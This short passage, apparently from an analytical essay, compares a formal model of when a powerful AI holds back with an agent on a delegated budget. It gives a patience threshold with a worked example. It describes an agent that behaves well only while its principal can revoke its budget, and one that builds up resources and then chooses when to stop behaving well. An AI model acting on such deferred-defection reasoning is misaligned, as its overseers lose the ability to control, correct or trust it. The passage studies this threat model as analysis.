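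*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 30, the AI limits itself when *δ* is at least 0.78. Thompson argues that an AI would probably be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

The two AIs are patient for different reasons. Thompson's AI already has power over people and holds back because it wants what they will produce. An agent with a delegated budget holds back because its principal can still take the budget away. It loses that reason once it has enough to do without the principal. Whether it would then behave like Thompson's AI depends on how much it still needed from people. Neither paper models an agent that builds up its budget through good behaviour and then decides when to stop behaving well.
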